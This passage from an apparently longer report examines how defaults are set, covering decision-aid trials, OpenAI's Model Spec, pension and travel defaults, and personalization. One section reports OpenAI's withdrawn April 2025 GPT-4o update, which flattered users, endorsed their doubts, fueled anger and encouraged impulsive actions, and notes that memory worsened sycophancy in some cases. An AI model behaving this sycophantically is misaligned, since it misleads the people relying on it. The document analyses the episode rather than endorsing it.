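| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Uncertainty about personal values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 | 55 |
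| Patient leaves the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
| Regret, out of 100 | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |

The first result is the most relevant to elicitation. If 40 percent of patients would otherwise make an informed choice that matched their values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise the figure to 70 percent. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in this result, because so few of the trials measured it, but high confidence in the other results in the table.

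The trials tested whole decision aids, so they cannot separate the benefit of asking patients about their values from the benefit of giving them facts. Better knowledge alone could help patients choose treatments that match their values. A patient who wants to avoid incontinence above all can act on that wish only if she knows which treatment is likely to cause it.

Visits lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average when clinicians used the aid during the consultation, and their length did not clearly change when patients used it beforehand. An extra minute or two is not much time for a decision about surgery, although developing a separate aid for each decision also takes work.

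Results for decision aids can be less encouraging when the aids address a particular decision. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a meta-analysis from 2019, found that the aids possibly increased men's knowledge and slightly reduced their conflict about the decision. It found no apparent effect on whether men discussed screening with their doctors or were screened. Only two of the trials began recruiting after the major studies of screening had reported results, so most of the aids relied on weaker evidence about benefits and harms.

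Decision aids can improve men's choices without changing the screening rate. Suppose 50 of 100 men would have the test without an aid. If the aid leads ten men who fear overtreatment to decline and ten who fear cancer to accept, the total stays at 50, but twenty men make a better choice. The total would also stay at 50 if nobody acted on the aid. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask each man what he values and compare his answer with his choice, which only a tenth of the trials in the Cochrane review did.

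### The defaults of an AI assistant

Before an AI assistant knows anything about a user, it has to make many assumptions, such as how formal to be, how long its answers should be and how frankly to disagree. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and distinguishes them from rules that no user can change.

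| Kind of rule | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refusing to help make a bomb | Nothing a user or developer writes |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | An explicit instruction or hints in the conversation |

Developers, who build their own products on OpenAI's models, can also change defaults within these limits. The two kinds of default differ in how much evidence the assistant needs before it departs from them. The assistant may reply in short, casual sentences if the user writes that way, but it should not infer from a user's political remarks that she wants a slanted account of the facts. OpenAI's reason is that a change in factual stance should be visible to the user rather than happen gradually.

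This division is sensible because some wrong inferences do much more harm than others. A user can notice an overly casual reply and ask for a different one, but may never notice that an answer is slanted. Hard rules protect other people as well as the user, so no amount of information about what the user wants would justify an exception.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also separates a short list of hard constraints from a larger set of adjustable defaults. Businesses can change these defaults, and users can too, within the limits those businesses set.

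OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company removed most of the detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new section on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the distinctions in the table probably still hold. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow it.

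ChatGPT users can also change some defaults in a menu. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list settings for basic style and tone, warmth and emoji use. According to the same notes, OpenAI changed the defaults several times in the first five months of 2026. It made the default personality more conversational, then more measured, and later reduced bullet points and teasing phrases at the ends of replies. Users who never open the menu get these changes without being asked.

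Companies rarely publish how many people change such settings, but one change of default gives an indication. ChatGPT offers slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Before August 2025, users who wanted one had to select it. GPT-5 then introduced a system that switches to reasoning automatically. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that the daily share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent.

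Few people had selected a reasoning model themselves, though many received one once the system made the choice. The models and usage limits changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled comparison. The figures also concern the choice of model, and people may be quicker to change a tone that annoys them than to switch models. Even so, they give reason not to treat an untouched setting as a sign that the user likes it.

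### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, it gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favorable results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

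OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, and said it was exploring ways for the public to help shape the default.

Surveys of AI users support the general point, since no model in the PRISM study was a majority's first choice. But the main problem here was that people's immediate reactions to a reply were a poor measure of what they wanted from an assistant over time. Differences between users explain little of what went wrong. A person can enjoy praise for a bad business plan and still, on reflection, prefer to have heard about its flaws. If everyone reacted this way, a default trained on their ratings would be wrong for everyone, even if they all had the same preferences.

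Personalization would not fix that error and could make it worse. An assistant trained separately on each user's ratings would learn what kind of flattery works on each person. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A menu of personalities is safer in this respect, because a user who wants a blunt assistant can choose one before she knows which of her ideas it will criticize.

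OpenAI was still correcting the default a year and a half later. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on the day OpenAI revised the Model Spec, it also updated GPT-6 to reduce flattery. The change applied to people using ChatGPT for free, on the cheaper Go plan or without signing in. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same.

### Defaults tailored to the person

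A company or government can set a different default for each person or group, based on traits such as age or on past choices. Cass Sunstein argues for this approach in *Deciding by Default* (2013). Personalized defaults can avoid many of the errors of a uniform default, and they save people the time and effort of making an active choice.

How much tailoring helps depends on both the decision and how well traits predict preferences. Suppose traits explain 17 percent of the variation in how travelers in the varied population value an hour, the same share as for risk taking in the Global Preference Survey. Tailored defaults would then recover only about 22 cents of the $5.25 that a uniform default loses per booking, because nearly every group would still have an average above $30 an hour and so would get the same default.

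If the direct flight cost $90 more instead of $60, the same traits would be far more useful. The average traveler would then be indifferent between the flights, so even a weak prediction could change which one should be the default. Tailoring the default would recover about $6.60 of the roughly $16 loss. Weak predictors are therefore worth considering mainly when the average user has little preference between the options.

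A default based on a group average also treats individuals as typical members of their group. The sex difference in risk taking is so small that an employer would misjudge a great many women if it put their pensions into cautious funds by default.

Because people tend to keep defaults, giving groups different defaults can create the evidence that seems to justify doing so. Suppose half of the men and half of the women at a company want a cautious fund. The employer makes it the default for women and a riskier fund the default for men, and half of the people whose default doesn't match their preference never change it. Then 75 percent of women and 25 percent of men will hold the cautious fund. An analyst who looked only at these holdings would infer a large difference in preferences between the sexes, although there is none. To avoid this, the employer could estimate preferences from active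 decisions, or from people whose defaults it had assigned at random.

Privacy is a separate objection to tailoring, and it is strongest when the personal details an employer would need are the ones that would most improve the default. Carroll and colleagues list inheritances, a spouse's savings, past investment returns and children among the things that affect how much a worker should save. An employer that knew all this could set a good default, but many employees would not want their employer to know it. The employer could ask them to volunteer the information, but it would be simpler and less intrusive to ask how much they want to save.

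Carroll and colleagues say that few employers tailor savings defaults, partly because they fear legal trouble if they treat employees differently. A personalized default may also count as financial advice, which carries its own legal duties. The main exception to uniform defaults is the target-date fund, which usually holds more stocks while a worker is young and moves toward safer investments as retirement approaches. By 2007, such funds were the default in half of American plans with automatic enrollment.

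Age is probably easier to defend than sex or ethnicity for this purpose. It directly affects how long the money can stay invested before retirement, and the employer already has the worker's date of birth. Workers who stay in the plan also pass through the same ages, so they get much the same treatment over a career. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the idea to savings rates by linking automatic increases to age instead of time with the current employer.

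OpenAI also uses age, but to protect younger users. Since December 2025, its Model Spec has included additional principles for users aged 13 to 17, which restrict some kinds of role play and encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults. These principles reflect a judgment about what is safe for teenagers more than a guess about what they prefer, so a teenager's objection is not a reason to drop them. To apply them, OpenAI has to know or estimate its users' ages, which raises the privacy problem again.

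Defaults based on a person's own past choices avoid stereotyping and often require no new information. A travel assistant can preselect an aisle seat for someone who picked one on her last five flights. In pensions, Choi and colleagues propose that a worker who has reached a high savings rate at one job could start at that rate in the next. This works only if the person actually made the earlier choice. If a worker stayed at 3 percent because she never got around to changing it, a system that carried the rate forward would apply one employer's guess to the rest of her career. The system should carry over only the rates that workers chose, and ask other workers what rate they want.
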